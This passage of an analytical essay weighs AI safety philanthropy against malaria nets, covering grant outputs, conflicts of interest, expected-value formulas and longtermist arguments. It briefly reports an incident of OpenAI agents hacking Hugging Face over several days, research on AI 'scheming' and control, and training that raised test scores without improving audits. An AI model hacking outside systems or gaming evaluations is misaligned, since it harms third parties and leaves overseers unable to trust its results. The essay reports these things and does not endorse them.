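To judge a grant, we need to separate outputs from outcomes. An output is what a grant pays for directly, such as a net, a paper or a trained researcher. An outcome is the change the donor wanted, such as a child who survives. Among its biggest successes, Coefficient Giving's 2025 letter lists an outcome for global health, over 100,000 lives saved, but an output for AI. It says the organization "jumpstarted the field" and supported people who went on to do influential research.

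### Why there is no count of disasters prevented

Campos and Schiff explain in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* why funders of AI safety can't do much better than this. The disasters they fear are rare or have never happened, so there are few cases to learn from. If no disaster comes, nobody can tell which grant prevented it, or whether any did. Environmental funders can measure water quality or carbon emissions, but AI safety funders have to use indirect signs of progress, which they choose based on what they already believe makes AI dangerous. Two funders can therefore look at the same company's safety team and disagree about whether it reduces the risk.

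Trials can't settle it either. Researchers could randomise villages in Niger, but there is only one AI industry.

It is also hard to know what would have happened without the grant. Campos and Schiff imagine a researcher, Alice, who gets a grant for work that ten other teams are also doing. If the others would have found her results anyway, the grant achieved much less than it would seem from her papers. Some sceptics add that AI companies would have paid for much of this research because customers want models they can trust. That is plausible for research that makes products more reliable, but less so for research whose findings would embarrass the companies.

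### What the grants have produced

The best-documented result of this spending is trained people. In 2019, Coefficient Giving gave $250,000 to a student project that became ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS), a programme that pairs new researchers with mentors. Its first cohort had five fellows. MATS now runs several cohorts a year, each with around 100 people. It admits 4–7% of applicants and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security.

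The 80% includes many people who would have found these jobs without MATS, because it chooses a few very able people who already want them. Comparing its alumni with applicants who narrowly missed a place would give a better estimate of the programme's effect. That estimate would still measure an output, jobs in AI safety, and not whether the people in those jobs made any AI system safer.

Research is the next output. Coefficient Giving made more than 200 grants for technical AI safety in 2025. One of its grantees, Redwood Research, did early work on AI control, which means limiting the harm a model can do even if it works against its developers. Redwood's chief scientist also helped investigate an incident in which OpenAI's agents spent several days hacking Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Work like this leads to an outcome when it causes a company to change how it trains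 or releases a model.

Evidence about policy is thinner. Campos and Schiff say that ideas from the field's first two research institutes have spread into government, and point to the creation of a US AI Safety Institute. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that Paul Christiano, who founded the non-profit where METR began, is head of safety at that institute's successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. So people from this small field hold public office. But governments might have acted anyway once ChatGPT had made AI a public issue, and a government institute is an output, whereas keeping a dangerous model off the market would be an outcome.

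Most of the money is too recent to judge. In 2026, Coefficient Giving has made most of the grants above $20 million that it has ever made for catastrophic risks. It describes four of this year's AI grants:

| Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution | $160 million | New organisation for alignment research, led by Geoffrey Irving |
| Redwood Research | over $70 million in two years | Expanding its technical research |
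| Epoch AI | $68 million in three years | Tripling its capacity to track AI progress |
| Institute led by Jacob Tsimerman | $10 million to start | Encouraging top mathematicians to work on AI safety |

The funder calls these dollar figures "a proxy" for the number of good opportunities it is finding, though supporters sometimes cite them as if they were achievements. The funder's largest AI safety grant ever went to Resolution, which had no record of its own. The grant may turn out very well, but so far it shows only how confident the funder is in Irving.

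### One method that worked, and a warning

How models behave is the closest thing to an outcome that anyone can measure today. Two findings from Anthropic in 2026 show why even that is hard to interpret.

In May, Kutasov and colleagues reported in *Teaching Claude Why* that they had trained older Claude models to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas. The models' misbehaviour then fell to about zero on a test that put them in fictional dilemmas of their own, which is quite different from giving advice. Training directly on cases like those in the test also improved the test score, but the model did no better in separate audits.

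In December, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" (*Interpretability team priorities update*). He said attempts to shape Claude's character had often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

Both can be true, because a method that carries over to new situations is valuable when most methods don't. The failed comparison is the most useful part of the May study for someone judging a grant. A grantee's better score on a test that resembles the training data shows very little.

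Anthropic's own staff did this work, so neither finding is the result of a grant. A defender could claim some indirect credit for the grants, since Berger says MATS alumni make up a meaningful share of the safety staff at some of the biggest companies. A critic could use the same fact to argue that donors are paying to train a rich company's workforce.

### The charge that safety work sped up AI

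Critics also say that the field helped create the danger it warns about. Much of the history supports them. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 to speed up the arrival of human-level AI, and the institute only began working on the risks in 2005. Yudkowsky later introduced the founders of DeepMind to Peter Thiel, MIRI's main donor, who became DeepMind's first investor. Nick Bostrom's book about the danger, *Superintelligence*, partly motivated the founding of OpenAI, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. Dario Amodei led the safety team at OpenAI before leaving to start Anthropic, which now competes with OpenAI.

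In Jacobin, Jacob Davis extends the charge to research, arguing that several kinds of safety research have failed to solve alignment but have made models considerably better at their tasks. One is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. People in the field call such side effects "capabilities externalities", and some take them seriously enough to act. Lightcone Infrastructure, which is central to the AI safety community, closed one of its main programmes because it couldn't tell whether the programme had done more good than harm.

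Davis also argues that AI safety fails the funder's own tests, which favour neglected problems that money can help to solve. He says that nobody has a reliable technical plan for safe AI, and that Anthropic, which he calls a leading AI safety organisation, has just opened its stock market listing at around $1.5 trillion. The first point is serious, although a field can make useful progress without a complete plan. In the second, he confuses a company's value with spending on safety. Investors are paying for a share of Anthropic's future profits, and very little of that money may go to work that would slow the company down.

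Most of the episodes above involved private investors and personal introductions, so they count against the movement's influence more than against its grants. The exception is the $30 million that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) gave OpenAI in 2017. In return, Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board.

Criticism of the grant began within weeks. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, calculated that it was larger than all the funder's other AI safety grants combined. Hoffman argued that if OpenAI didn't need the money, the benefit it got from the deal was a respected funder's endorsement of it as a safety project.

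Campos and Schiff describe the later argument over whether the grant sped up AI progress. Critics say it did, by contributing to OpenAI's success. Defenders, citing Dustin Moskovitz, who funded the grant, reply that OpenAI would otherwise have raised funds slightly earlier or from someone else. If so, the grant made little difference to the pace of AI, while the board seat may have given safety more weight inside the company.

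The defence is persuasive about the money, since $30 million is only 3% of the $1 billion that OpenAI's founding donors had announced. But it doesn't answer Hoffman's objection, because a safety funder's endorsement is harder to replace than cash. It also doesn't show that the grant did any good. What the board seat changed at OpenAI is mostly confidential, so outsiders can't weigh it against the alleged harm. Both sides have to guess what OpenAI would have been like without the grant, so anyone who cites it as a proven disaster or success is claiming too much.

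### Who gets the money, and who judges the work

Davis supports his charge of self-funding by citing the "dizzying number" of conferences, think tanks and fellowships that AI safety grants pay for within one self-selecting community.

AI safety funders can reasonably pay specialists, as malaria charities do, and a new field has to train people before it can do anything else. But a malaria charity's results are easier to check independently. Families outside the charity receive the nets, and researchers who have never met its staff can count how many children sleep under them. In AI safety, the people who do the research are often friends with those who evaluate it and those who approve the next grant.

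Transformer describes how close these links are. METR has hired people from Coefficient Giving and 80,000 Hours, and its founder and several of its researchers came from leading AI companies. Christiano is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving. Many researchers publish on the community forum LessWrong instead of sending papers to journals, partly because even the fastest conferences take about three months. The article quotes a group of scientists who compare research on "scheming" by AI models with attempts fifty years ago to teach apes language, in which researchers who badly wanted a result read too much into what they saw. The scientists take the risk of scheming seriously and want better evidence for it.

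Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses. At least in this case, the money did not prevent criticism.

A funder whose friends own shares in an AI company may also be slow to support anything that would hurt it. Williams (2026) argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the movement has grown too close to the companies. Scharpf (2026) makes a harsher accusation in *How Silicon Valley uses 'effective altruism' for moral laundering*. The companies don't always welcome the association. eNCA calls Amodei a key figure in the movement's early days but notes that he now denies any link to it.

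Some of the ties are easy to document. Karnofsky joined Anthropic in January 2025 and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, Dario's sister. Joe Carlsmith, who worked on AI strategy at the funder, also left for Anthropic that year. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith promised to make sure he would stay financially comfortable if the company's shares lost value, but acknowledged "some ongoing risk of distorting incentives". A reader asked why someone who would help assess Claude's character should own shares at all. Berger's letter presents MATS as one of the funder's great successes and mentions in a footnote that Berger's wife has worked there since December.

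These ties don't show that a particular grant was bad. In a field this small, a funder that refused to deal with friends and former colleagues would have few experts left to consult. But outsiders need to know about the ties, and the funder's policy makes that harder. According to its *Relationship Disclosure Policy*, Open Philanthropy generally stopped publishing its staff's relationships with grantees in August 2017, a few months after the OpenAI grant, and removed most of the old disclosures from its website. It did this to protect people's privacy, and it still publishes a disclosure when it thinks others could learn from it. It has a separate process for handling conflicts, but readers have to trust that the process works.

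### Karnofsky's case against rough estimates

When results are this hard to measure, supporters often multiply a guess about the danger by a guess about how much a grant would reduce it. The resulting estimate is far higher than any GiveWell reports for nets. In 2011, while at GiveWell, Karnofsky explained why a donor should hesitate to act on such an estimate.

GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011) starts with two restaurants, one with three reviews that average 5 stars and another with 200 that average 4.75. Most people would trust the second more, because three good reviews could easily be luck. The beer site BeerAdvocate corrects for this by adding ten imaginary average reviews, of 3.66 each, to every beer. A beer with three 5-star reviews scores 3.97, and one with a hundred scores 4.88.

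Karnofsky wanted donors to treat charities the same way. Before looking at an estimate, a donor has some idea of how much good a grant usually does. This is called a prior. If the prior and the error in the estimate both follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, the right way to combine them is an average in which each counts in proportion to its precision:

adjusted value = (m/s² + x/e²) ÷ (1/s² + 1/e²)

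Here *m* is the average of the prior, *s* is its standard deviation (how much grants typically differ from that average), *x* is the new estimate and *e* is the standard deviation of its error. Dario Amodei, who founded Anthropic ten years later, worked out the mathematics for the post.

Suppose an ordinary grant is worth 1 unit of good, with a standard deviation of 1. An AI grant has an estimated value of 100, with an error of 100. The top of the formula is 1 + 100/10,000, or 1.01, and the bottom is 1.0001, so the adjusted value is about 1.01, and the estimate has hardly any effect. A health grant has an estimated value of 10, with an error of 1. The top is 11 and the bottom is 2, so the adjusted value is 5.5. This is more than five times the AI grant's adjusted value, even though the health grant's original estimate was only a tenth as large.

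This also shows that the right discount depends on how rough the estimate is and how far it lies from the prior. A common way of being cautious ignores both and uses a round number picked for safety. For example, a supporter might say, "Even if you divide my estimate by ten, it still matches the health grant." Dividing 100 by ten gives 10, but the formula gives 1.01.

In the comments on Karnofsky's post, the philosopher Toby Ord pointed out that it criticizes bad calculations of expected value, though people sometimes read it as an attack on the concept. Amodei went further. He thought explicit calculations are often too hard to do well and common-sense rules can work better. He added that most of the extreme technological threats people had proposed were too far off and too poorly understood for anyone to do much about them. That objection has weakened now that researchers have powerful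 models to test.

### Where the formula goes wrong

Ord also objected to the bell curve. Under a normal prior with an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, a grant worth 100 is 99 standard deviations above average, and so practically impossible. If a hundred independent teams each estimated the grant's value, with an error of 100 each, and their results averaged 100, the combined error would fall to 10. The formula would still give an adjusted value of only 2, even though no sensible donor would dismiss that much evidence.

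Suppose instead that 99 grants in 100 follow the old prior, but one in 100 is a huge success worth 100. The results are then very different:

| Independent estimates averaging 100 | Combined error | Normal prior | Prior with rare successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1.01 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 50 | 1.04 | 7.7 |
| 25 | 20 | 1.25 | about 100 |
| 100 | 10 | 1.98 | about 100 |

If the prior includes rare, huge successes, good evidence can establish that a grant is exceptional. But a single very rough estimate, as in the first row, adds little to the case for AI grants. The 1% chance of a huge success already puts the value at 2 before any estimate, and the estimate raises it only to 2.6. Karnofsky's formula is wrong about what good evidence can show, but his advice not to take one rough guess literally still holds.

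The estimates also have to be independent. Estimates from twenty-five researchers who read the same forum and make the same assumptions may be little more informative than an estimate from one of them.

Nobody knows the right prior for AI grants. David Barry, a commenter on Karnofsky's post, showed how much the choice of prior matters even in health. He took an estimate of $100 per life saved for treating a parasitic disease and assumed it described one of the best 5% of such charities. A typical charity would then need about $4,500 to save a life if most charities' costs per life saved differed by up to a factor of 10,000, but $260 if they differed by only a factor of ten.

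### The case for grants that usually fail

Karnofsky later argued for hits-based giving, in which a funder accepts that most grants will fail, since a few successes can do enough good to make up for them. If one grant in 100 succeeds and is worth 500 ordinary grants, the 100 grants average at least 5 times the value of an ordinary grant, which is nearly as good as the health grant above.

Coefficient Giving supported late-stage trials of the R21 malaria vaccine, which countries are now giving to millions of children. It was also the earliest major funder of the American campaign to build more housing, when the campaign had almost no organisers. Berger describes MATS as the same sort of success, and says early AI grants in general "felt highly speculative at the time".

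The argument is sound, but these examples don't tell us how often such grants succeed, because Berger chose them for having succeeded. If the true success rate is one in 1,000, the same set of grants averages about 0.5 from its successes and is probably worse than bed nets. To estimate the rate, a donor would need a list of all the funder's early bets, including those that failed.

Success is also harder to recognise in AI grants than it was with the vaccine. Health workers can count doses and deaths, so everyone can recognise a successful vaccine. Berger measures the success of MATS by the size of the programme and the jobs its alumni have, so the funder may be counting a large output as a hit.

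A donor also can't judge by a bad year. If each of 200 grants has a 1% chance of a huge success, there is a 13% chance that none of them succeeds. A worthless programme would also have no huge successes, so a donor could mistake it for an unlucky one for a long time.

### Signs that an AI grant programme is failing

A donor therefore needs signs that appear before any disaster does, and that don't depend on the funder's opinion of its own grants. These would be reasons to cut an AI programme or look at it much more closely:

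- Methods that its grantees develop keep improving scores on the tests they were designed for, but not in audits by other people.
- After several years, the funder can't name a model that a company changed, delayed or withheld because of work it paid for.
- AI companies use the research mainly to make their products more capable.
- Many of the people it trained now build more powerful models, or work in safety jobs that companies would have filled just as well without them.
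- Researchers outside the community can't reproduce the main findings, or nobody has asked them to try.
- The funder publishes its successes but never a list of grants that failed, and it didn't write down beforehand what failure would look like.
- Its grantees rarely criticise companies in which its donors, staff or their families own shares.
- Spending grows much faster than the funder's ability to check it. Coefficient Giving says staff time is now its main constraint, and it approved the grant for Tsimerman's institute 12 days after the first conversation. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the main investigator. Speed makes sense if time is short, but it also makes it more important to go back afterwards and find out what the money did.

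## Weighing deaths now against the lives of future people

Suppose the AI grants make a disaster slightly less likely. Some children have still died because the money didn't buy malaria nets. Whether moving the money was right depends partly on how much weight to give people who will be born only if the disaster doesn't happen.

The philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. *David Thorstad*, an episode of Pierson and Gibert's bioethics podcast, quotes his conclusion. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much bigger than the difference between peace and the first war, because the second war would also prevent all the lives that could have followed. He expected most people to think the opposite.

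### The case for strong longtermism

In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) used this idea to make a comparison with bed nets. They argue that in the most important decisions people face, such as where to give money or which career to choose, the best options are those that do the most for the far future, meaning more than about a hundred years from now. They also argue that most of the good these options do comes in that period.

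They assume that nets save one life per $4,000, so $100 saves 0.025 of a life. For AI, they assume at least a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe as bad as extinction this century, well below the 1% to 10% that experts tend to give. They also assume that $1 billion of well-chosen spending would prevent at least one in a hundred of those catastrophes. The $1 billion would then have at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting a catastrophe, and a $100 gift's share of that chance would be at least one in a trillion.

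The value of that chance depends on how many people the future will hold. The smallest of their three figures, 10¹⁴, assumes that humanity stays on Earth for a million years, with ten billion lives a century. The larger ones allow some chance that people settle space or that computers come to host conscious minds. The table shows how many lives $100 is worth in each case:

| $100 spent on | 10¹⁴ future lives | 10¹⁸ | 10²⁴ |
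|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 100 | 1 million | 1 trillion |
| Preventing pandemics | 0.02 | 200 | 200 million |
| Detecting asteroids | 0.00003 | 0.3 | 300,000 |
| Bed nets (this century only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

With the smallest estimate of the future population, only AI safety beats bed nets, and the AI safety figure has the least evidence behind it. Astronomers can count asteroids, but Greaves and MacAskill say there is no hard quantitative evidence for AI safety work, so they chose the inputs by judgment.

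Their estimate leaves a lot of room for error, since 100 lives per $100 is 4,000 times the figure for nets. They say a sceptic could favour nets by putting the risk from AI at 0.001% and assuming that $1 billion removes only 0.001% of that risk. Spending $100 on AI would then be worth 0.001 of a life. They consider that combination of assumptions unreasonable, but admit that the question is contentious.

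They also made their estimate when the field was tiny. In 2020, Open Philanthropy was the only major foundation focusing on these issues, and it spent under $30 million a year on them. Under its new name, it expects to commit over $1 billion to AI safety in 2026. Greaves and MacAskill call neglect crucial to their argument, so a donor can't assume that the next billion will achieve as much as they thought the first would. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney point out that the standard arguments establish only a minimal form of longtermism and leave open whether a more expansive form is right.

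The argument also depends on future lives counting as much as present ones. If lives counted for 1% less with each year further in the future, the million years on Earth would be worth only about ten billion lives today. The $100 for AI safety would then be worth 0.01 of a life, less than the nets. Most philosophers reject such a discount because they can't see why the date of a death should change how bad it is. Economists are more divided. In one survey of specialists, 38% agreed that this discount rate should be zero.

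Some people think extinction harms nobody who would have come later, because people who are never born don't miss anything. Greaves and MacAskill reply that an AI disaster might leave a large population alive. For example, a dictator with superintelligent AI could rule for as long as civilisation lasts, and preventing that would improve the lives of people who will exist anyway. This reply applies only to AI disasters that people survive, so it doesn't support spending on asteroid detection.

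### Duties to people who need help now

The best-known critics object to different parts of the comparison, but none argues that future people don't matter at all. Some of their objections also apply to funding bed nets.

Peter Singer mostly objects to how much emphasis the long-term future receives. According to Oxford Political Review's *Is AI Safety ‘Rather Speculative Long-Termism’?* (2019), he thought that too many resources were going into "rather speculative long-termism", and that worrying about AI taking over would make effective altruism a very narrow movement. In a 2021 essay republished by Common Dreams, Singer accepted that people alive today might decide whether humanity ever spreads through the galaxy, but warned about what such a belief can justify. He gave the example of Marx, who never imagined that a regime would terrorise people in his name, but whose vision of communism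 gave Lenin and Stalin a justification for their crimes.

Singer advised reducing the risk of extinction in ways that also help people now or soon. He thought helping people escape poverty and get an education was as likely to improve the long-run future as almost anything else, and would be good even if it didn't.

The last part is hard to dispute. But Singer gives no evidence that fighting poverty is nearly the best way to protect the long-run future, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if it were, one that Greaves and MacAskill call, borrowing a phrase, "surprising and suspicious convergence". On atrocities, they answer that serious moral limits hold even when the stakes are very high, and that there is almost always another way to do the same good. France, for instance, could have become a liberal democracy without the Terror. Moving a donation from bed nets to AI doesn't cross that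 kind of limit, so Singer's warning is more relevant to governments and fanatics than to donors.

Singer credits Émile Torres with the point that longtermism can make every problem short of extinction seem almost insignificant. Torres made the point about climate change in Current Affairs' *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* (2021), and saw longtermism as a deeper reason why Jaan Tallinn, a technology investor who funds work on existential risk, had played down climate change. Singer presents this as an objection to letting future people outweigh everyone else. Worldview diversification largely answers the objection because it gives malaria work its own budget.

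Torres has since turned against the whole movement, calling it a dangerous cult in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (2026). Torres begins with the movement's conduct, including its links to Sam Bankman-Fried, the FTX founder now in prison for fraud, and the purchase of an $18.5 million "castle" in Oxfordshire. These may be good reasons not to trust the movement with money, but someone who accepted all of them could still think that people born in 2300 count as much as people born today.

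The philosopher Alice Crary makes a more radical objection in *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (2023). She cares about future people and says that social movements have long been fighting for "a just and livable future", but she rejects the way longtermists add up well-being across centuries as if they were looking at the world from outside. Crary thinks nobody can see injustice from that viewpoint, because recognising it requires knowing the history of who harmed whom. She also denies that it makes sense to ask in the abstract whether an extra happy person makes the world better, so she considers totals based on the answer meaningless.

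If Crary is right, her objection also applies to GiveWell's comparisons. Her earlier essay *Against 'Effective Altruism'* attacks the idea of doing the "most good" for anyone, living now or in the future. Crary sees helping others as one moral aim among several, and thinks it can conflict with the others, such as giving people what they are owed. Some effective altruists have answered that they could also measure the effects of social movements, but she thinks better measurement can't fix a mistaken viewpoint. She criticises Singer on the same grounds, since he would go back to helping the poor but keep the method.

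A global health advocate therefore can't use Crary's argument against AI safety and then cite the $5,000 cost of saving a life. A donor who agrees with Crary could still pay for nets, perhaps as a matter of justice, but couldn't claim that nets do more good per dollar than the alternatives.

Contractualism supports nets more directly. On this theory, we must be able to justify our actions to each person they affect, and small benefits to many people don't add up to outweigh a large benefit to one. In GiveWell's model for Ituri, 300,000 children get nets they would otherwise have lacked and 2,500 fewer die, so a net lowers a child's chance of dying by about 1 in 120. *If Contractualism, Then AMF* (the Against Malaria Foundation) argues that no future person has a claim nearly as strong, because any particular future person has almost no chance of ever existing. This is true even if future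 people matter as much as everyone else.

Greaves and MacAskill reply that refusing to add up small benefits rules out too much. A single soldier in the Second World War made almost no difference to any other person's prospects, but may still have had a duty to fight. Climate policy changes who will be born, yet governments clearly ought to limit warming for the sake of people in the next century. They argue that when enough is at stake, we ought to choose one of the best options, provided it doesn't violate a serious moral limit or require too great a sacrifice.

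They admit that none of their examples involves giving up a chance to save many identified people, which is how critics tend to picture the choice. Nets only partly fit that picture, since nobody knows which of the 300,000 children will be among the 2,500. Heikkinen, writing about an earlier version of their paper, thinks the conflict with theories like contractualism is too deep for longtermists to adapt their view, and that they would do better to argue that those theories are wrong.

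### Why a high risk makes the future worth less

David Thorstad, a philosopher who once worked with Greaves at Oxford, disputes longtermists' mathematics while granting their ethics. Many longtermists believe that humanity is in great danger and that reducing the danger has astronomical value. In *High risk, low reward*, he argues that the first belief undermines the second.

He starts with a simple model, which he credits to Toby Ord, one of the founders of effective altruism. Each century that humanity survives is worth *v*, and each century carries the same risk *r* of extinction. The expected value of the future is then

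v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

This comes to only four centuries' worth of value if the risk is 20% a century, but 999 centuries' worth if the risk is 0.1%.

Now suppose a donor can cut this century's risk by a fraction *f*, from *r* to (1 − *f*)*r*, without changing the risk in later centuries. The chance of surviving this century rises by *fr*. If humanity survives, it gets this century's value plus a future just like the one it faced at the start, which together are worth v + v(1 − r)/r, or v/r. The gain is therefore

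fr × v/r = fv

In this calculation, halving this century's risk gains the same amount whether the risk is high or low. A higher risk gives the donor more to remove, but it also means that humanity will probably die out soon afterwards anyway. Halving a 20% risk adds 10 percentage points to the chance of reaching a future worth five centuries, a gain of half a century. Halving a 2% risk adds one percentage point to the chance of reaching a future worth fifty centuries, which is also a gain of half a century. Even removing all of this century's risk gains only one century.

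Even counting only one century, AI safety can save more lives per dollar than nets. Suppose the century holds ten billion lives, AI accounts for all the risk, and $1 billion removes 1% of it, as Greaves and MacAskill assumed. The gain would be 100 million lives, or 10 for each $100. That is far less than a trillion, but it is 400 times the figure for nets. Nets would save more lives per dollar only if the $1 billion removed less than one part in 40,000 of the century's risk. Thorstad's result removes the astronomical numbers, but whether AI safety beats nets still depends on *f*, which nobody knows how to measure. Thorstad says his argument does little against work worth doing for the sake of people alive today.

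Longtermists can make the model more favourable by assuming that each century will be better than the last. If value grows linearly, the gain becomes fv/r. A 10% cut in risk is then worth half a century when the risk is 20%, and fifty centuries when it is 0.2%. Growth therefore strengthens the case for reducing risk mostly when the risk is already small. Without growth, cutting the risk by 10% in every future century, which is much harder, gains only five-ninths of a century if the risk starts at 20%.

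The best reply is that risk will fall sharply if humanity survives the current period. The astronomer Carl Sagan called this period the "time of perils": people have learned to make technology that could destroy them but haven't yet learned to control it. If the danger lasts *N* centuries and the risk then drops to *s*, the gain is

fv[1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + fr(1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × v(1 − s)/s

The first part is the gain during the dangerous centuries, which is always less than *fv*. The second is the extra chance of reaching safety, multiplied by the value of the safe future. With a 20% risk in each dangerous century, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth this many centuries:

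| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

The gain is large only if the danger is short and the later risk is very low. Thorstad compares this to a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. It makes sense to spend a lot on surviving if the danger lasts a weekend, but if it lasts a year, the person will almost certainly die whatever they do and might as well enjoy the time they have.

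Thorstad doubts that risk will drop so far. Ord and others hope humanity will become wiser, but don't explain how this would make it thousands of times safer. Richer societies might spend more on safety, but new technology causes most of the risk, and safety technology can itself be dangerous. For example, a system for deflecting asteroids can also be used to steer one into Earth. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids, but a superintelligent AI that took over Earth could probably reach Mars too. Ord also estimates that all natural risks together, including asteroids, have only a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century, compared with 1 in 6 for all risks.

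He sets aside the reason that matters most to AI donors, which is that a powerful AI people could trust might end the time of perils by managing the other risks. If that AI arrives within ten years, the dangerous period could be very short. But surviving the arrival of AI doesn't guarantee a future worth having, since the same technology could keep a dictator in power.

Even a 1% chance that the table's best case is correct is alone worth 1.6 centuries, compared with 0.1 in the simple model. In Pierson and Gibert's interview, Thorstad lists the time of perils among longtermists' most speculative ideas. Even so, a 1% chance that it is true makes the gain many times larger, though still far from astronomical.

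### Tiny chances of enormous gains

Dylan Matthews's wizard example from 2015 was an early expression of the worry about basing decisions on small probabilities. Greaves and MacAskill describe a starker choice between saving a thousand lives for certain and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10¹⁸). The gamble has an expected value of a million lives, so anyone who simply maximises expected value has to take it, even though it would almost certainly save no one and leave the thousand to die.

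An obvious solution is to ignore probabilities below some threshold. An argument by Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, which Greaves and MacAskill summarise, shows a drawback of doing so. In the argument, someone starts with the certain thousand lives and accepts a series of trades, each of which cuts the chance of success by a tenth and multiplies the number of lives by ten. Each trade looks good by itself, but after about 262 of them, the chance is down to one in a trillion. Anyone who rejects the final gamble has to either refuse one of the trades or give up the rule that if B is better than A and C is better than B, then C is better than A. If they refuse a trade because of a threshold, they have to refuse it however many more lives are at stake.

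A threshold also makes the answer depend on how people divide up the money. Suppose a group ignores anything less likely than one in a million. It would fund a $1 billion programme with a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting a catastrophe. But if 100,000 people each gave $10,000, each would have only a one-in-ten-billion chance of making the difference, so they would all refuse to fund a programme they would have approved together.

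People also act on small risks every day. Driving 500 miles carries about a one-in-a-million risk of death, and nobody thinks wearing a seat belt is fanatical. Greaves and MacAskill conclude that small probabilities probably don't defeat their argument for society as a whole, but they are less sure about individual donors. They call the worry about small probabilities one of the most plausible ways their argument might fail.

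Small probabilities also affect their estimates of the size of the future. A one-in-a-billion chance that people will fill the Solar System is enough to justify an estimate of 10¹⁸ lives. A donor who dislikes relying on that chance can use 10¹⁴ instead, and AI safety still comes out ahead on their other assumptions. The remaining question is whether the whole field has a reasonable chance of helping. If it does, a donor who contributes a tiny share of that chance is like a voter in an election. If the whole field has only a one-in-a-trillion chance, donating is like paying the wizard, because even the combined effort of all donors would almost certainly achieve nothing.

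### Not knowing what our actions will do

A shopping trip can change who meets whom, which children are born and what their descendants do for centuries. Greaves and MacAskill think we can usually ignore these unknown effects because they cancel out in expectation. For example, going shopping is no more likely than staying at home to lead to the birth of a future tyrant.

The good and bad effects of AI grants don't cancel out so neatly, because we have specific reasons to expect both but no reliable way to weigh them. Safety research might prevent a disaster, or it might make AI more useful and so speed up its development. Thorstad told Pierson and Gibert that lobbying about extinction had caused a backlash against AI regulation in general, which made it harder to pass rules on fraud and deepfake pornography.

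The size of the future makes this problem worse. Suppose a $1 billion programme will either lower the risk of extinction by 1 in 100,000 or raise it by the same amount, and that the future holds 10¹⁴ lives. If the chance that it helps is 50.1%, the programme saves two million lives in expectation, eight times as many as spending the money on nets. If the chance is 49.9%, it loses two million lives in expectation, and nobody can estimate the effect of a grant precisely enough to tell the two cases apart.

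Greaves and MacAskill answer that it is too pessimistic to think AI safety work is as likely to backfire as to succeed, since its whole purpose is to make AI safer. That is a good reply for research on limiting what a dangerous model can do, but a weaker one for a grant like the 2017 one to OpenAI, because OpenAI also builds more powerful AI.

They also imagine someone in the Middle Ages who wanted to help the far future. That person might have spread Christianity, perhaps by force, without any idea that science would matter more. Greaves and MacAskill accept that we may be just as ignorant, but think we should still act on our best estimates. They add that a donor who can't find a good programme could fund research or save the money until there is one. If AI timelines are short, there may not be time for either.

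The long-run effects of nets are unknown too. Greaves and MacAskill count only the lives that nets save in the near future and say that they leave out the long-run effects. But a child who survives malaria grows up, works, votes and may have children, and so affects population, politics and the climate. If 10¹⁴ lives are at stake and $1 billion of nets changed the risk of extinction by just 1 in 400 million, that would matter as much as the 250,000 lives the nets save directly. Nobody knows whether nets have such an effect, or whether it would be good or bad.

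So a donor can't dismiss AI safety because its distant effects are unknown and then choose nets because they do the most good *overall*. The donor could defend nets by saying that the duty to save a child doesn't depend on what happens in the year 3000, or by counting only effects that people can reasonably foresee. Both defenses are sensible, but neither is a reason to ignore an AI disaster that people can foresee happening in the next ten years.

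### If the danger is large and near

Suppose a donor believes there is a 10% chance of an AI disaster killing everyone within ten years, and that a well-funded safety field could reduce that chance by a tenth, to 9%. The field then has a 1 in 100 chance of preventing the disaster, so the objection about tiny probabilities is much weaker. Discounting also makes little difference, since a rate of 1% a year reduces the value of a life ten years from now by only about 10%.

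The objection about duties to the living also changes, because living people are now among those in danger, and the case for acting may not depend on future people. A contractualist would have to consider that the field's work lowers everyone's chance of dying by 1 in 100, slightly more than a bed net does for a child in Ituri. But one grant's share of that reduction would be far smaller, so a contractualist who judged grants one at a time could still prefer nets.

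A donor who expects disaster soon still can't count on 10²⁴ future lives without also arguing that the risk will fall afterwards. A danger that is close doesn't make the distant future safer. If later centuries are as risky as this one, Thorstad's mathematics implies that removing a tenth of the risk now gains about a tenth of a century.

Crary's objection is unaffected, because she rejects this kind of calculation however large or close the danger is. The worry that the work might backfire also remains. If a donor can't tell whether a grant will make AI safer or just make it arrive sooner, a larger risk only makes a wrong guess more harmful. But if the danger is near, the donor at least has a chance to find out, because within a few years it should be possible to see whether the work led any company to change or delay a model.

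## Repeating the comparison for people alive today

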